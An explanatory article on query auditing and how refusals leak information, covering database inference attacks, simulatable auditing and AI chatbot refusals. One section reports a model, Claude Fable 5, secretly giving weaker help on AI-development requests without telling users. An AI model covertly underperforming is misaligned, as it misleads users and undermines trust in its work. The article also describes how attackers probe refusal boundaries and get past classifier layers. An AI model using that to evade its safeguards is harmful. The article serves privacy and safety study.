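# Query auditing and the information revealed by refusals

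## How can refusing to answer give information away?

Query auditing is the practice of checking each question put to a confidential database and refusing those whose answers would disclose protected information. For instance, a hospital might publish average ages for large groups of patients but decline to give the average for a group of one. A refusal can itself give information away, because someone who knows when questions are refused can work out the reason for a particular refusal, and sometimes that reason is the protected information itself. The subject developed around databases, but the same problem faces anyone who answers some questions and declines others, including government offices and, more recently, the companies that run AI chatbots.

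### Eight files and one secret

Suppose that a cabinet holds eight files and exactly one of them contains a secret. The keeper knows which one, never lies, and has orders never to confirm where the secret is. The keeper therefore says "no" when asked about a harmless file and declines to answer when the true answer is "yes". If a visitor asks about file 3 and the keeper declines, the secret must be in file 3. The keeper has followed orders, but the refusal has revealed as much as a "yes" would have.

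Writers on security call anyone in the visitor's position the attacker, whatever the motive, and the files that might still hold the secret are the attacker's candidates. Before the first question there are eight equally likely candidates, so each has a probability of 1/8. These starting probabilities are called the prior, and the updated probabilities after a reply are called the posterior. After a refusal on file 3, the posterior probability is 1 for that file and 0 for the rest; after a "no", it is 0 for file 3 and 1/7 for each of the other seven. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) describes a codebreaker's knowledge in the same way, as a list of possible messages with a probability attached to each. In Shannon's terms, a system has perfect secrecy when an intercepted message changes none of those probabilities.

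The information a reply gives the attacker can be measured in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds gives one bit, because it halves the number of candidates. Finding one file among eight takes three such halvings, so learning the secret's location gives three bits. Because the secret's location determines this keeper's reply, a reply that had probability *p* beforehand gives log₂(1/*p*) bits. The refusal on file 3 had a probability of 1/8 and gives all three bits, while a "no" had a probability of 7/8 and gives only about 0.19. Weighted by these probabilities, a question about a single file gives an average of 1/8 × 3 + 7/8 × 0.19, or about 0.54 bits.

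An attacker who asks about one file at a time needs about 4.4 questions on average, and seven at worst, to find the secret. Asking about groups of files takes fewer questions. The keeper applies the same rule to groups, saying "no" if the secret is outside the group and refusing to answer if it is inside.

| Question | Chance of a refusal | Bits from a refusal | Bits from a "no" | Average bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
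| Is it in this one file? | 1/8 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| Is it in one of these two? | 1/4 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Is it in one of these four? | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any of these, to a keeper who always refuses | 1 | 0 | never happens | 0 |

Suppose the secret is in file 6 of eight. The attacker asks whether it is in files 1 to 4 and hears "no", which leaves 5 to 8. The attacker then asks about 5 and 6, and the keeper declines to answer, which leaves those two. The attacker asks about 5, hears "no", and knows the secret is in 6. Three questions are always enough, wherever the secret is, because a refusal halves the remaining files just as a "no" does. Adding files is a poor defence, because doubling their number adds only one question, and twenty questions are enough to search a million files.

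The bottom row of the table describes a keeper who declines every question about the files, harmless or not. The attacker gets the same response whether the secret is in file 3 or file 7, so the posterior equals the prior and the yield is zero, however many questions follow. By Bayes' theorem, a refusal multiplies the odds between two candidates by the probability that the keeper would refuse if the first were true, divided by the probability if the second were true. If the two probabilities are equal, the odds don't change. This keeper makes them equal by deciding from the question alone, without looking in the files. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) turned this idea into a general defence for databases. But when the keeper refuses every question, an honest visitor can no longer find out that seven of the eight files are harmless.

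Some of these figures depend on the prior. If a rumour had put the chance that it was file 3 at one in two, a question about that file would have yielded a full bit on average instead of 0.54. Shannon conceded that prior probabilities are often hard to determine outside artificial cases, but argued that for ciphers only extreme errors in them matter much. His argument relies on the enormous number of possible messages, so it may not apply to a cabinet of eight files. The worst outcome, however, is the same under any prior that gives file 3 some chance, because the first keeper's refusal then identifies it with certainty.

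### Why assume that the attacker knows the policy?

This reasoning assumes that the attacker knows the refusal policy, the rule the keeper uses to decide which questions to decline. A visitor who did not know it might attribute the refusal to boredom or to a blanket instruction. Keeping the policy secret therefore seems like an easy way to stop refusals from giving information away.

Cryptographers long ago rejected the equivalent assumption, that an attacker doesn't know how the system works. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, the second of which held that a cipher system must not require secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without causing trouble. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern form, which is that security must depend only on the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Shannon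 likewise assumed that "the enemy knows the system", and defended this against the complaint that real enemies often don't. He argued that the assumption is safe because it is pessimistic, and realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to find the system out eventually.

Shannon also replied that a codebreaker who does not know which type of cipher produced a message can treat the type as one more unknown and give each possibility a probability. An attacker can treat the cabinet keeper's policy the same way. Suppose the attacker thinks it equally likely that the keeper is selective (declining only when the true answer is "yes") or declines everything. A refusal on file 3 then raises the probability that its answer is "yes" from 1/8 to 2/9, which is only suggestive. The attacker can find out which policy the keeper follows by asking about file 4, so hiding the policy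 causes a delay of one question. If the keeper says "no", the keeper must be selective, and the earlier refusal proves that the answer for file 3 is "yes". If the keeper declines again, the keeper must decline everything, because a selective keeper would never refuse on two different files, and the probability for every file returns to 1/8.

Real policies vary more than these two, and a casual user may never work one out, so the assumption overstates what most people learn from most refusals. It is still the right assumption for judging a design, because the people worth defending against will put in the effort and can share what they learn.

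Shannon also observed that the keys an encipherer might have chosen matter to the enemy as much as the one actually chosen, because a system has no secrecy without those alternatives. Similarly, declining to talk about file 3 protects the secret to the extent that the keeper would also have declined if the secret were somewhere else.

### What can a refusal reveal?

In the cabinet example, the attacker knew that a secret existed and knew the rule for refusing, so the only thing left to learn was the protected answer. A refusal can reveal a database's protected answer in the same way. Shmatikov's *Query Auditing* gives students the example of a system that reports that three numbers sum to 15, then refuses to give the largest. It would refuse only if all three were 5, so the refusal reveals the answer. In less simple cases, a refusal may reveal something else without revealing the protected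 answer.

A refusal can reveal that a secret exists. Suppose the cabinet may hold no secret at all, and the attacker thinks the chances are even. The keeper declines every question if there is a secret and truthfully says "no" to every question if there isn't. A single refusal then gives the attacker one full bit about whether a secret exists and nothing about where it is. Always declining was perfect when the cabinet was certain to hold a secret, but to hide whether one exists, the keeper would also have to decline when the cabinet is empty. Shannon distinguished ciphers, which hide what a message means but not that it exists, from concealment systems such as invisible ink, which hide its existence. He left concealment out of his theory as primarily a psychological problem, so his definition of perfect secrecy does not cover this kind of leak.

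A refusal may also show that the holder knows something. Shmatikov's slides compare the database example with two witnesses who declined to answer questions on the advice of counsel: Oliver North, over the sale of American arms to Iran, and David Duncan, the former auditor of the energy company Enron. Silence from a witness who could have said "I don't know" may suggest that the witness knows something, but how strongly depends on the same ratio as before. Silence is weak evidence if lawyers give the same advice to clients with nothing to hide, but it would be close to a confession if only the guilty took that advice. Language models can also reveal that they hold a secret. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) reports on a model that refused more often when part of its secret appeared, and that sometimes mentioned having one.

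A refusal can also reveal which requests a policy restricts. This matters when the keeper wants to hide the policy itself, which is common with AI systems. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026. Its model Claude Fable 5 had been identifying requests for help with building advanced language models and giving weaker help with them, without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's reason for hiding the restriction: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". After an outcry, Anthropic apologised, called the choice the wrong tradeoff, and made the restriction visible. Flagged requests would now pass openly to an older model, and developers using the API would receive a reason for the refusal.

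Visible refusals let users rephrase, complain or go elsewhere, but they also let attackers map the boundary of the refusal policy. Kerckhoffs's principle supports making refusals visible. Petitcolas draws a wider lesson from it, that every secret in a security system is a potential source of breakage, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace. The boundary of a refusal policy is much harder to replace than a cipher key, because moving it changes what the system will help with.

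### How does a language model come to refuse?

A developer can train a language model to refuse by favouring responses that decline dangerous requests and help with the rest. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests about producing biological or chemical weapons, for example, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The boundary a model learns this way is less exact than the keeper's rule. In the biology tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 0.998 for responding safely to the most severe prompts and 0.978 for not refusing harmless ones, so it refused about one harmless prompt in fifty. OpenAI also trained the model with a second, stricter boundary for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. In principle, a user who is refused where others get an answer could therefore learn something about how the company has classed the account.

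The other source of refusals is a filter, a separate classifier that monitors the conversation and can intervene regardless of what the model would have done. An input filter blocks a user's message before the model answers it, and an output filter blocks the model's reply before the user sees it. Some filters check both together. The system in Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* first screens all traffic with a probe that takes little compute and reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Exchanges that look suspicious go on to a more powerful classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the system, reports that the system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or one request in two thousand.

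Developers usually run trained refusals and filters together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists both, along with detection after the fact, and warns that the extra checks will sometimes stop legitimate work. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's own refusals separately from the classifiers so that their mistakes are less likely to coincide and a trick that gets past one is less likely to get past the other. An outsider may be able to tell which layer produced a refusal. A polite paragraph in the model's usual voice suggests training, while a notice that the system has switched models suggests a filter.

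Anthropic's Fable 5 came close to the case of the keeper who declines everything. At launch, its filter blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, because Anthropic could not yet separate dangerous requests from ordinary ones reliably enough. A student whose question was blocked learned only that it was about biology, which the student already knew. In August 2026, after several weeks of rewriting the filter's rules and retraining it, the company narrowed the block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the fall in biology-related blocks at about 85%. The questions still blocked include professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, along with a margin of probably harmless ones. The change helped honest users a great deal, but each remaining block now reveals more about which questions are dangerous. Suppose, for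 illustration, that 10 of every 100 blocks at launch fell on questions with a real potential for harm, and that the update removed 85 of the other 90. The chance that a blocked question was hazardous would then have risen from one in ten to two in three.

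## How did denied database queries reveal the data?

A statistical database holds records about individuals but gives outsiders only statistics about groups. *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) uses the example of a table of names, ages and salaries. The names and ages are public, and anyone may ask for the total salary of everyone aged 35, but no outsider should learn what a particular person earns. The question about total salary is an aggregate query, which is a request for one number computed from all the records in a selected set, such as a sum, count, average, median or maximum.

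Answers that are harmless separately can be revealing together. Someone who gets the total salary of the 35-year-olds, and then the total for all of them except Ms Lee, can subtract to find her salary. Refusing queries about small groups doesn't prevent this, because both groups are large. Denning, Denning and Schwartz studied this way of getting round a limit on group size in *The Tracker* (1979). InformIT's textbook chapter *Computer Security and Statistical Databases* divides the defences into perturbation, which answers every query approximately, and query restriction, which denies some queries and answers the rest exactly. Query auditing is a form of query restriction that takes account of what the user has already learned.

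An auditor needs a definition of harm. The classical one is full compromise, which happens when the answers leave only one possible value for some entry. This standard is lenient, since answers that narrow a salary to $50,000 or $50,001 do not count as a compromise. Jonsson and Krokhin therefore also analysed a stricter test, under which narrowing an entry to a small number of values counts as well.

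Offline auditing applies the definition after the fact to a list of queries and their true answers, so it can detect a compromise but not prevent one. Online auditing takes queries one at a time and decides whether to answer each. Kenthapadi and colleagues showed in 2005 that using an offline method for online auditing can fail badly. In this design, the auditor adds the new answer to the list before each reply, runs the offline check, and denies the query if the check finds a compromise.

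### Early rules for safe queries

Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, imagined a database of nine political donors. Users could ask only for the total given by donors who shared an attribute, such as an industry, a party or a region. The twelve possible totals, each covering three donors, together determined all nine contributions. An attacker who already knew that the first donor gave $60,000 could work out another donor's contribution from just two totals. Sugar industry donors gave $120,000 and north-eastern donors gave $90,000. The groups shared two donors, and the first donor was the third member of the north-eastern group. The remaining sugar donor therefore gave $120,000 − $90,000 + $60,000 = $90,000.

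Their remedy was to limit the size and overlap of queries. Suppose every query must sum exactly *k* entries, no two queries may share more than *r* entries, and the attacker knows *l* entries in advance. Dobkin and colleagues proved that a compromise then takes at least 1 + (*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r* queries. If *k* is 100, *r* is 1 and the attacker knows no entries in advance, the minimum is 100 queries, and a database of fewer than 5,050 entries cannot be compromised at all. They also constructed an attack that succeeds in 199 queries on a database of at least 9,901 entries. Reiss (1979) worked on the same problem in *Security in databases*. Kenthapadi and colleagues cite a guarantee of (2*k* − (*l* + 1))/*r* queries from this early work, which is also 199 in the example.

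These rules are safe but very restrictive. A researcher who has asked about one group of 100 patients can't ask about another group that shares even two of them. Their advantage over later auditors is that a denial reveals nothing about the data, because the auditor checks only which entries a query covers, not the values of those entries.

Chin and Özsoyoğlu (1982), in *Auditing and Inference Control in Statistical Databases*, presented a practical way to keep track of a user's past queries instead of limiting in advance how much the queries could overlap. For sums of real numbers with no known limits, each answered query is a linear equation, and the auditor can check whether some combination of the equations isolates a single entry. The auditor doesn't need the answers for this check, because the same combination works whatever the totals are.

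Maxima are different because the same queries can reveal a value with one set of answers and be safe with another. In an example from Shmatikov, the maximum of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is 9, and the maximum of *x*₁ and *x*₃ is 4. Since *x*₁ can be at most 4, *x*₂ must be 9. If both answers had been 9, no value would be certain, because either *x*₁ or both of the others could be 9 (assuming that values may repeat). Looking at the answer first can therefore help an auditor deny as few queries as possible. *Security problems on inference control for SUM, MAX, and MIN queries* (Chin, 1986) gave efficient offline methods for maxima and minima, but showed that auditing a mixture of sums and maxima is NP-hard, meaning that no method is fast in every case unless P = NP.

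*Auditing Boolean attributes* (Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan, 2003) studies entries that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. Knowing the possible values helps the attacker. Suppose the answers are *x* + *y* + *w* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1 and *x* + *z* = 1. These equations have infinitely many solutions if the entries can be any real numbers, but only one if they must be 0 or 1. The last two equations make *x* and *y* equal. They can't both be 1, because the first sum would exceed 1, so both are 0, and *w* and *z* are both 1.

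Kleinberg and colleagues proved that finding such compromises is coNP-complete, which again rules out a method that is always fast unless P = NP. They also showed that no entry is compromised if every entry has a partner with the opposite value that appears in exactly the same queries, because swapping their values would leave every answer unchanged. An auditor can use this condition as a cautious rule and deny any query it can't show to be safe. Jonsson and Krokhin later classified the problem for every type of query over a finite range of values. Each type either has a polynomial-time method or is coNP-complete, given a conjecture that Andrei Bulatov and Dmitriy Zhuk proved independently in 2017.

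Designers also had a reason to check the actual answers when the data was Boolean. The sum of any group of Boolean entries reveals every entry in the group if they are all 1. As Shmatikov points out, an auditor that guarded against every possible answer would therefore have to deny every query. Checking the actual values avoids this, but it makes the auditor's refusals depend on the answers, so an attacker can use the refusals to infer information about the data.

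### The denial that gave away three values

In Kenthapadi and colleagues' main example, three numbers sum to 15 and the auditor denies a query for their maximum. The entries are real numbers, and the auditor denies a query only if the answer would reveal an entry's exact value.

The attacker can work out the maximum from the denial. It can't be below 5, because three numbers below 5 can't add up to 15. If it were above 5, the auditor would have answered, because the answer would not have revealed any entry. A maximum of 7, for instance, is consistent with 7, 5 and 3 in any order and with many other combinations. The maximum must therefore be 5, which is possible only if all three entries are 5.

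An attacker can do the same in an ordinary query language, without selecting individual records. Suppose someone asks for the sum of salaries in a department, then the number of people, then the highest salary. The auditor reports a total of $200,000 and a count of four, but denies the maximum. The average is $50,000. Giving the maximum would reveal someone's salary only if it equalled the average, so the denial shows that all four people earn $50,000. This could easily happen where an employer pays everyone on the same grade the same salary.

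In a third example, which Shmatikov credits to Nissim, every entry is known to lie between 0 and 100. The definition of a breach is stricter here, and one occurs if the attacker can confine any entry to an interval of width 1. The attacker asks for *d*₁ + *d*₂ and gets a denial. Answering would have caused a breach only if the sum was at most 1 or at least 199, so both entries lie either between 0 and 1 or between 99 and 100. The attacker then asks for *d*₂ + *d*₃, and the auditor answers 50. That rules out a *d*₂ of 99 or more, so *d*₁ and *d*₂ are between 0 and 1 and *d*₃ is between 49 and 50. The attacker has confined all three entries to intervals of width 1, although the auditor answered only one query and that answer would not have been a breach on its own.

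The interval example shows two separate faults in using an offline auditor online. The attacker learned something from the denial immediately, and the auditor then left the denial out when it checked the later query. It considered only past answers, which were consistent with any value of *d*₂ from 0 to 50.

In general, the attacker's candidates are all the databases consistent with the answers so far, and a denial rules out every candidate for which the auditor would have answered. In the sum and maximum example, infinitely many candidates add up to 15, and the denial rules out all but one. An offline auditor examines only the list of answers, so it doesn't account for what a denial reveals. Its verdict on that list is correct, but the attacker can also use the denials.

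### How much could an attacker expose?

The leaks in the examples so far would be rare. Three entries chosen at random are seldom equal, and if the values in the interval example were spread evenly, only about one pair in 10,000 would trigger the denial. Leaks that rare might be tolerable, but Kenthapadi (2006) wrote in his doctoral thesis that earlier researchers had overlooked the problem, and that an attacker could use some of the auditors they had proposed to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. Kenthapadi and colleagues had given two such attacks in the 2005 paper, as proofs about published auditing methods rather than reports of break-ins.

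One attack uses only maximum queries on a database whose values are all different. The attacker divides the entries at random into groups of four and asks for the maximum of each group. The auditor always answers, because the largest value could belong to any of the four. In one group, for example, the entries are *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and their maximum is 90.

The attacker next asks for the maximum of *a*, *b* and *c*. If *d* is the 90, the true answer is smaller and would reveal that, so the auditor denies the query. If the 90 is among the other three, the auditor answers "90", which doesn't show which of them it is. A denial therefore tells the attacker that *d* is 90. If the auditor answers, the attacker asks for the maximum of *a* and *b*, and a denial now means that *c* is 90, by the same reasoning. If the auditor answers again, the attacker gives up on the group, because only queries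 about single entries are left and the auditor denies those whatever the values are.

The attacker succeeds if the largest value in a group of four belongs to *c* or *d*, which happens half the time. The attacker therefore learns one value from half the groups, or one eighth of the database. With 1,000 entries, the attacker makes about 690 queries and learns about 125 exact values and whom each belongs to. Each exposed value is the highest in its group, so in a salary database the attack mainly exposes higher-paid people.

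This method reveals the largest share of entries when the groups have four entries each. With groups of *k*, the attacker can drop entries one at a time until two are left, which finds the largest value in (*k* − 2)/*k* of the groups. This reveals (*k* − 2)/*k*² of all entries, or 11.1% for groups of three, 12.5% for four and 12% for five.

The other attack uses sum queries on Boolean entries and exposes all of them. Kenthapadi and colleagues adapted it from Dinur and Nissim's *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (2003). The attacker puts the entries in a random order and asks for the sum of each neighbouring pair. A sum of 0 would reveal that both entries are 0, and a sum of 2 that both are 1, so the auditor denies the query in either case. A sum of 1 reveals only that the two entries differ, so the auditor answers. The attacker therefore learns from each answer or denial whether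 the two neighbours are the same.

Suppose the database holds six entries, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0.

| Query | True sum | Auditor's response | What the attacker learns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 | Denied | The two are equal |
| *x*₂ + *x*₃ | 1 | 1 | The two differ |
| *x*₃ + *x*₄ | 0 | Denied | The two are equal |
| *x*₄ + *x*₅ | 1 | 1 | The two differ |
| *x*₅ + *x*₆ | 1 | 1 | The two differ |
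| *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₄ | 2 | 2 | The database is 110010 |

After the five pairs, the attacker has only two candidates left, 110010 if *x*₁ is 1 and its exact opposite, 001101, if *x*₁ is 0. The attacker can decide between them by asking for the sum of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₄, which is 2 in the first candidate and 1 in the second. The auditor classes this query as safe and answers it, because a sum of 2 shows that one of the three entries is 0 but not which one. The attacker has the entire database after six queries.

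An offline audit of the same session would find nothing wrong, because the auditor's four answers are consistent with three databases (010101, 101101 and 110010), and every entry is 0 in at least one of them and 1 in at least one other. The two denials rule out the first two databases, leaving only 110010.

For a database of *n* entries, the method takes only *n* queries, made up of *n* − 1 pairs and one resolving query. The data must include both 0s and 1s. If every entry were 1, the auditor would deny every pair, and the attacker would know that all the entries were equal but not whether they were 0 or 1. At least two of the pairs must also be denied, because otherwise any answer that could separate the two candidates would compromise an entry, and the auditor would deny the resolving query. In a large database with a fair number of both values, a random order almost always meets these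 conditions.

### Why don't extra denials at random fix this?

The attacks work because the auditor denies a query only when answering it would be unsafe. A natural fix is for the auditor to also deny some safe queries at random, so that the attacker can't tell which denials were necessary.

Suppose the auditor in the attack on maxima also denies one safe query in ten. When the attacker asks for the maximum of *a*, *b* and *c*, there is a 1/4 chance that *d* holds the group's largest value, in which case the auditor must deny the query. Otherwise the query is safe, and the auditor denies it one time in ten. By Bayes' theorem, a denial raises the probability that *d* is the largest from 25% to 77%. Full compromise in the strict sense may no longer occur, but the denial still reveals so much about *d* that preventing full compromise is a weak standard of privacy.

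The attacker can also repeat the query. If the auditor makes a fresh random choice each time, a second denial raises the probability to 97% and a third to 99.7%, while a single answer proves that *d* is not the largest. Remembering its choices and giving the same response to every query that covers the same records wouldn't protect the auditor, because the attacker can test the same fact with a different query. Suppose *e* belongs to another group, whose maximum is 80. Adding *e* to the query can't affect whether the maximum reaches 90, so the auditor must deny the maximum of *a*, *b*, *c* and *e* in exactly the cases where *d* is 90. Every entry from a group with a lower maximum gives the attacker another such query, and each one forces the auditor to make a new random choice.

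More decoys slow the attacker down, but they also deny honest users more answers that would have been safe to give. If an auditor denied 90% of safe queries, a single denial would raise the probability only from 25% to 27%. A patient attacker would still make progress, because 20 denials in a row on equivalent queries would raise it to 73%.

Another approach, developed in *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* (2015), is for the auditor to work out what each denial reveals and use that in later decisions. In the interval example, this would let the auditor detect that answering 50 was dangerous. But tracking denials is not enough when a single denial reveals the data. Suppose three entries sum to 15 and the attacker asks for their maximum. If all three are 5, answering reveals them, and so does a denial if the auditor denies the query only in that case. To make the denial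 safe, the auditor must also deny the query when the entries are 7, 5 and 3, even though the answer would then be harmless. Kenthapadi and colleagues based simulatable auditing on this principle.

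## What is simulatable auditing, and what does it cost?

Simulatable auditing restricts what an auditor may use to decide whether to answer a query. Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2013) define the restriction in *Denials leak information*, the full version of their 2005 paper. When a user who has made *t* − 1 queries makes query *t*, the auditor may use all *t* queries, its *t* − 1 earlier responses, and public knowledge, such as how salaries are generally distributed. It may not use the true answer to query *t* or anything else in the database.

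An attacker who has kept notes has everything on that list and also knows the refusal policy. The attacker could therefore run the auditor's program and find out whether it will deny a query before asking it. Shmatikov explains the name by saying that a simulator that has never seen the database can reproduce the auditor's decisions. A denial that the attacker could have predicted gives the attacker no new information.

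Bayes' theorem gives the same result. The auditor would make the same decision under any two candidates, so a denial leaves the odds between them unchanged. The auditor may use random numbers, provided they don't depend on the data, because the probability of a denial is still the same under both candidates. Since this holds at every step, everything the attacker learns in a session comes from the answers. This also repairs the offline check, which went wrong because it ignored denials.

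The argument comes from zero-knowledge proofs in cryptography, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. In such a proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. To show that nothing else leaks, cryptographers describe a simulator that can produce a realistic transcript of the conversation without knowing the secret. If the listener could have written the transcript alone, the real conversation can't have revealed the secret. Simulatable auditing applies this argument only to denials, because the answers are true and informative and nobody could simulate them without the data.

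A simulatable auditor has to deny the maximum of the three numbers that sum to 15, whatever they are, because it can't rule out a maximum of 5, which would reveal that all three are 5. The members of any group might all have the same value, so a user who has a group's sum can never get its maximum or minimum. If the user instead asks for the maximum first and gets 7, the auditor has to deny the sum, because a sum of 21 would reveal that all three numbers are 7.

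For some types of query, requiring the auditor to be simulatable causes no extra denials. The early limits on query size and overlap were already simulatable, as was the check on sums of real numbers with no known limits, because neither depends on the answers. For sums of Boolean entries, a simulatable auditor has to deny every query. For maxima, it has to deny more queries than it otherwise would, but it can still answer some.

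### Testing every possible maximum

An auditor for maximum queries must detect when a set of answers reveals an entry's exact value. An entry's ceiling is the lowest answer to any query that covered it. If the maximum of a group is 90, some member with a ceiling of 90 must have that value. If only one member has that ceiling, the attacker knows that member's value is 90.

The new answer could be any real number, but Kenthapadi and colleagues showed that the auditor needs to test only a finite number of values. Which entries a new answer would expose depends only on where it falls among the earlier answers to overlapping queries. If those earlier answers were 40 and 90, every new answer between them would expose the same entries, so one test covers that gap. The auditor also tests each earlier answer, one value below the lowest and one above the highest. Here it could test 39, 40, 65, 90 and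 91. With *l* different earlier answers there are 2*l* + 1 tests, and the auditor denies the query if any value that is consistent with the history would expose an entry.

Suppose values may repeat and the auditor has said that the maximum of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* is 90. The table shows the tests for four possible next queries.

| Next query | If the answer were 89 | If it were 90 | If it were 91 | Decision |
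| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum of *a*, *b*, *c* | *d* must be 90 | Safe | Impossible | Deny |
| Maximum of *a*, *b* | Safe | Safe | Impossible | Answer |
| Maximum of *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* | Impossible | Safe | *e* must be 91 | Deny |
| Maximum of *c*, *d*, *e*, *f* | Safe | Safe | Safe | Answer |

The attack on maxima began with the query in the top row. The simulatable auditor denies this query in every group, not only when *d* holds the 90, so the attacker learns nothing from the denial. But honest users lose harmless answers as a result. In a randomly chosen group of four people with different values, the answer would have been harmless three times in four, because someone other than *d* would hold the maximum.

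The table also suggests that a user can work within the rule by avoiding changes of a single person, which are the dangerous ones. After one answered query, an overlapping query gets an answer if it neither drops exactly one old member nor adds exactly one new member.

### How much may a probability change?

The query for the maximum of *a* and *b* passes the test, but it may still reveal a lot. If the answer is 80, the 90 must belong to *c* or *d*, and an attacker with no other information now gives each an even chance of being 90. The definition of full compromise allows this. In his thesis, Kenthapadi cites that definition's known limitations as the reason for developing a probabilistic notion of partial compromise.

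Under the new definition, the database owner divides the range of possible values into equal intervals. For every entry and every interval, the auditor calculates the probability that the entry lies in that interval, first before the session and then given all the answers. The answers are safe if the second probability divided by the first is always between 1 − λ and 1/(1 − λ), where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the owner chooses. If λ is 0.5, no probability may fall by more than half or more than double. The auditor needs a prior for the data, which is assumed to be public.

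Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely, there are four intervals of 25 points, and λ is 0.5. Each score starts with a 25% chance of falling in any given interval, and that chance must stay between 12.5% and 50%. A user asks for the sum of two people's scores. If the answer is 60, neither person can have scored more than 60, so the probability of the top interval falls to zero. If the answer is 100, each score could still be anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability, so the interval probabilities don't change. The answer would be safe only between about 86 and 114, and it has a 73% chance of falling outside that range.

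The auditor must decide without knowing which case it is in. For sums, Kenthapadi and colleagues' method generates random datasets that fit the assumed distribution and all the answers so far. Each dataset implies a possible answer to the new query, and the auditor estimates, by further sampling, whether that answer would push any probability out of bounds. It then calculates the fraction of datasets that would lead to a breach.

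The owner also chooses δ, the largest acceptable chance that an attacker ever achieves a breach, and *T*, the number of queries the guarantee must cover. The auditor denies a query if the fraction of unsafe datasets is more than δ/(2*T*). With δ at 1% and *T* at 100, this threshold is one in 20,000. For the sum of two scores, the fraction is far above the threshold, so the auditor denies the query, even when the true sum is 100 and the answer wouldn't have changed what an attacker believes about either score. For the sum of 100 people's scores, a breach would need an average below about 37 or above about 63. The chance of that is roughly one in 100,000, so the auditor answers.

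The threshold makes this guarantee weaker than the one for maxima. The maximum auditor denies a query if any possible answer would expose someone, however unlikely that answer is. A sum auditor that followed the same rule would deny almost everything, because any group might consist of people with top scores. It therefore answers queries when a breach is improbable enough. Any breach that does occur comes from an answer, since denials depend only on the history and the public prior and so remain uninformative.

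### The same flaw with one person's age

Auditing can also protect a single person who answers questions from websites. In *Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge-based Security Policies using Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, Mardziel, Magill and colleagues (2013) proposed giving each user a program that holds the user's data and estimates what each website's operator already believes about it. The user sets a limit on how confident an operator may become about the data, and the program refuses any question whose answer could raise the operator's confidence above that limit.

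Slides for a talk on the same work, *Knowledge-based Security Policies*, show how a natural version of this rule fails. The user is 24 and wants no website to be more than 15% sure of their age. A website asks whether the user is between 24 and 30. The agent works out how probable the website would consider the true age after a truthful "yes", and refuses if that probability is above 15%. Suppose a "yes" would give 24 a probability of 22% and each of the other six ages 13%. The agent then refuses for a 24-year-old but says "yes" for a 27-year-old and "no" for a 50-year-old. Only 24-year-olds get a refusal, so the refusal reveals the user's exact age.

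The rule also fails for the people who get an answer. A website that knows the rule can tell from a "yes" that the user isn't 24. That leaves six equally likely ages, each with a probability of 16.7%, which is above the 15% limit.

The remedy is to test every possible secret, not just the true one. The agent refuses if the answer for any possible age would take the website past the limit. It therefore refuses this question for everyone, including the 50-year-old who could safely have said "no". Mardziel and colleagues also considered a halfway rule that tests every possible answer against only the true secret, but they rejected it because the decision would still depend on the secret. In this example, it would still refuse only for 24-year-olds.

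Their example shows how a harmless answer can make a later question dangerous. On day 260 of the year, an advertiser asks whether Bob's birthday falls within the next seven days, and Bob's agent says "no". That leaves 358 possible days, which is well within Bob's 20% limit. The next day the advertiser asks again, this time about days 261 to 267. The first answer has already ruled out all of these except 267, so a "yes" would reveal the exact day. If the agent refused only in that case, the refusal would reveal it too. The agent must therefore refuse whatever Bob's birthday is, even though the answer would be a harmless "no" for 357 of the 358 remaining days.

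An advertiser who understands the rule can avoid the refusal by waiting. On day 265 the same question would cover five days that are still open, and a "yes" would give each of them a probability of exactly 20%, which Bob allows. The agent will answer a question every five days, but not every day.

### How many answers are lost?

The loss depends heavily on who is asking and about what. Nabar, Marthi and colleagues (2006) found in *Towards Robustness in Query Auditing* that an auditor of a large database can answer sum queries with few denials. Each sum gives the attacker one equation, and determining every entry takes as many independent equations as there are entries, so a database of 10,000 people can absorb many more varied queries than a database of 50. But size doesn't help a user whose question would isolate one person. Someone who has a department's total salary can't also get the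 total excluding Ms Lee, however many people work there.

*MaskIt* (Götz, Nath and Gehrke, 2012) measured the loss on real data from a different setting. Its software runs on a phone and either releases each reading of the user's location to apps or withholds it. The data came from the phones of 91 students and staff at MIT and covered more than 266,000 hours in 2004 and 2005. For each person, the researchers marked three places at random as sensitive and built a statistical model of the person's movements from the first half of the record. They tested several rules on the second half. The privacy limit was that no app's estimate of the probability that the person was in a particular sensitive place at any given time should rise by more than 10 percentage points.

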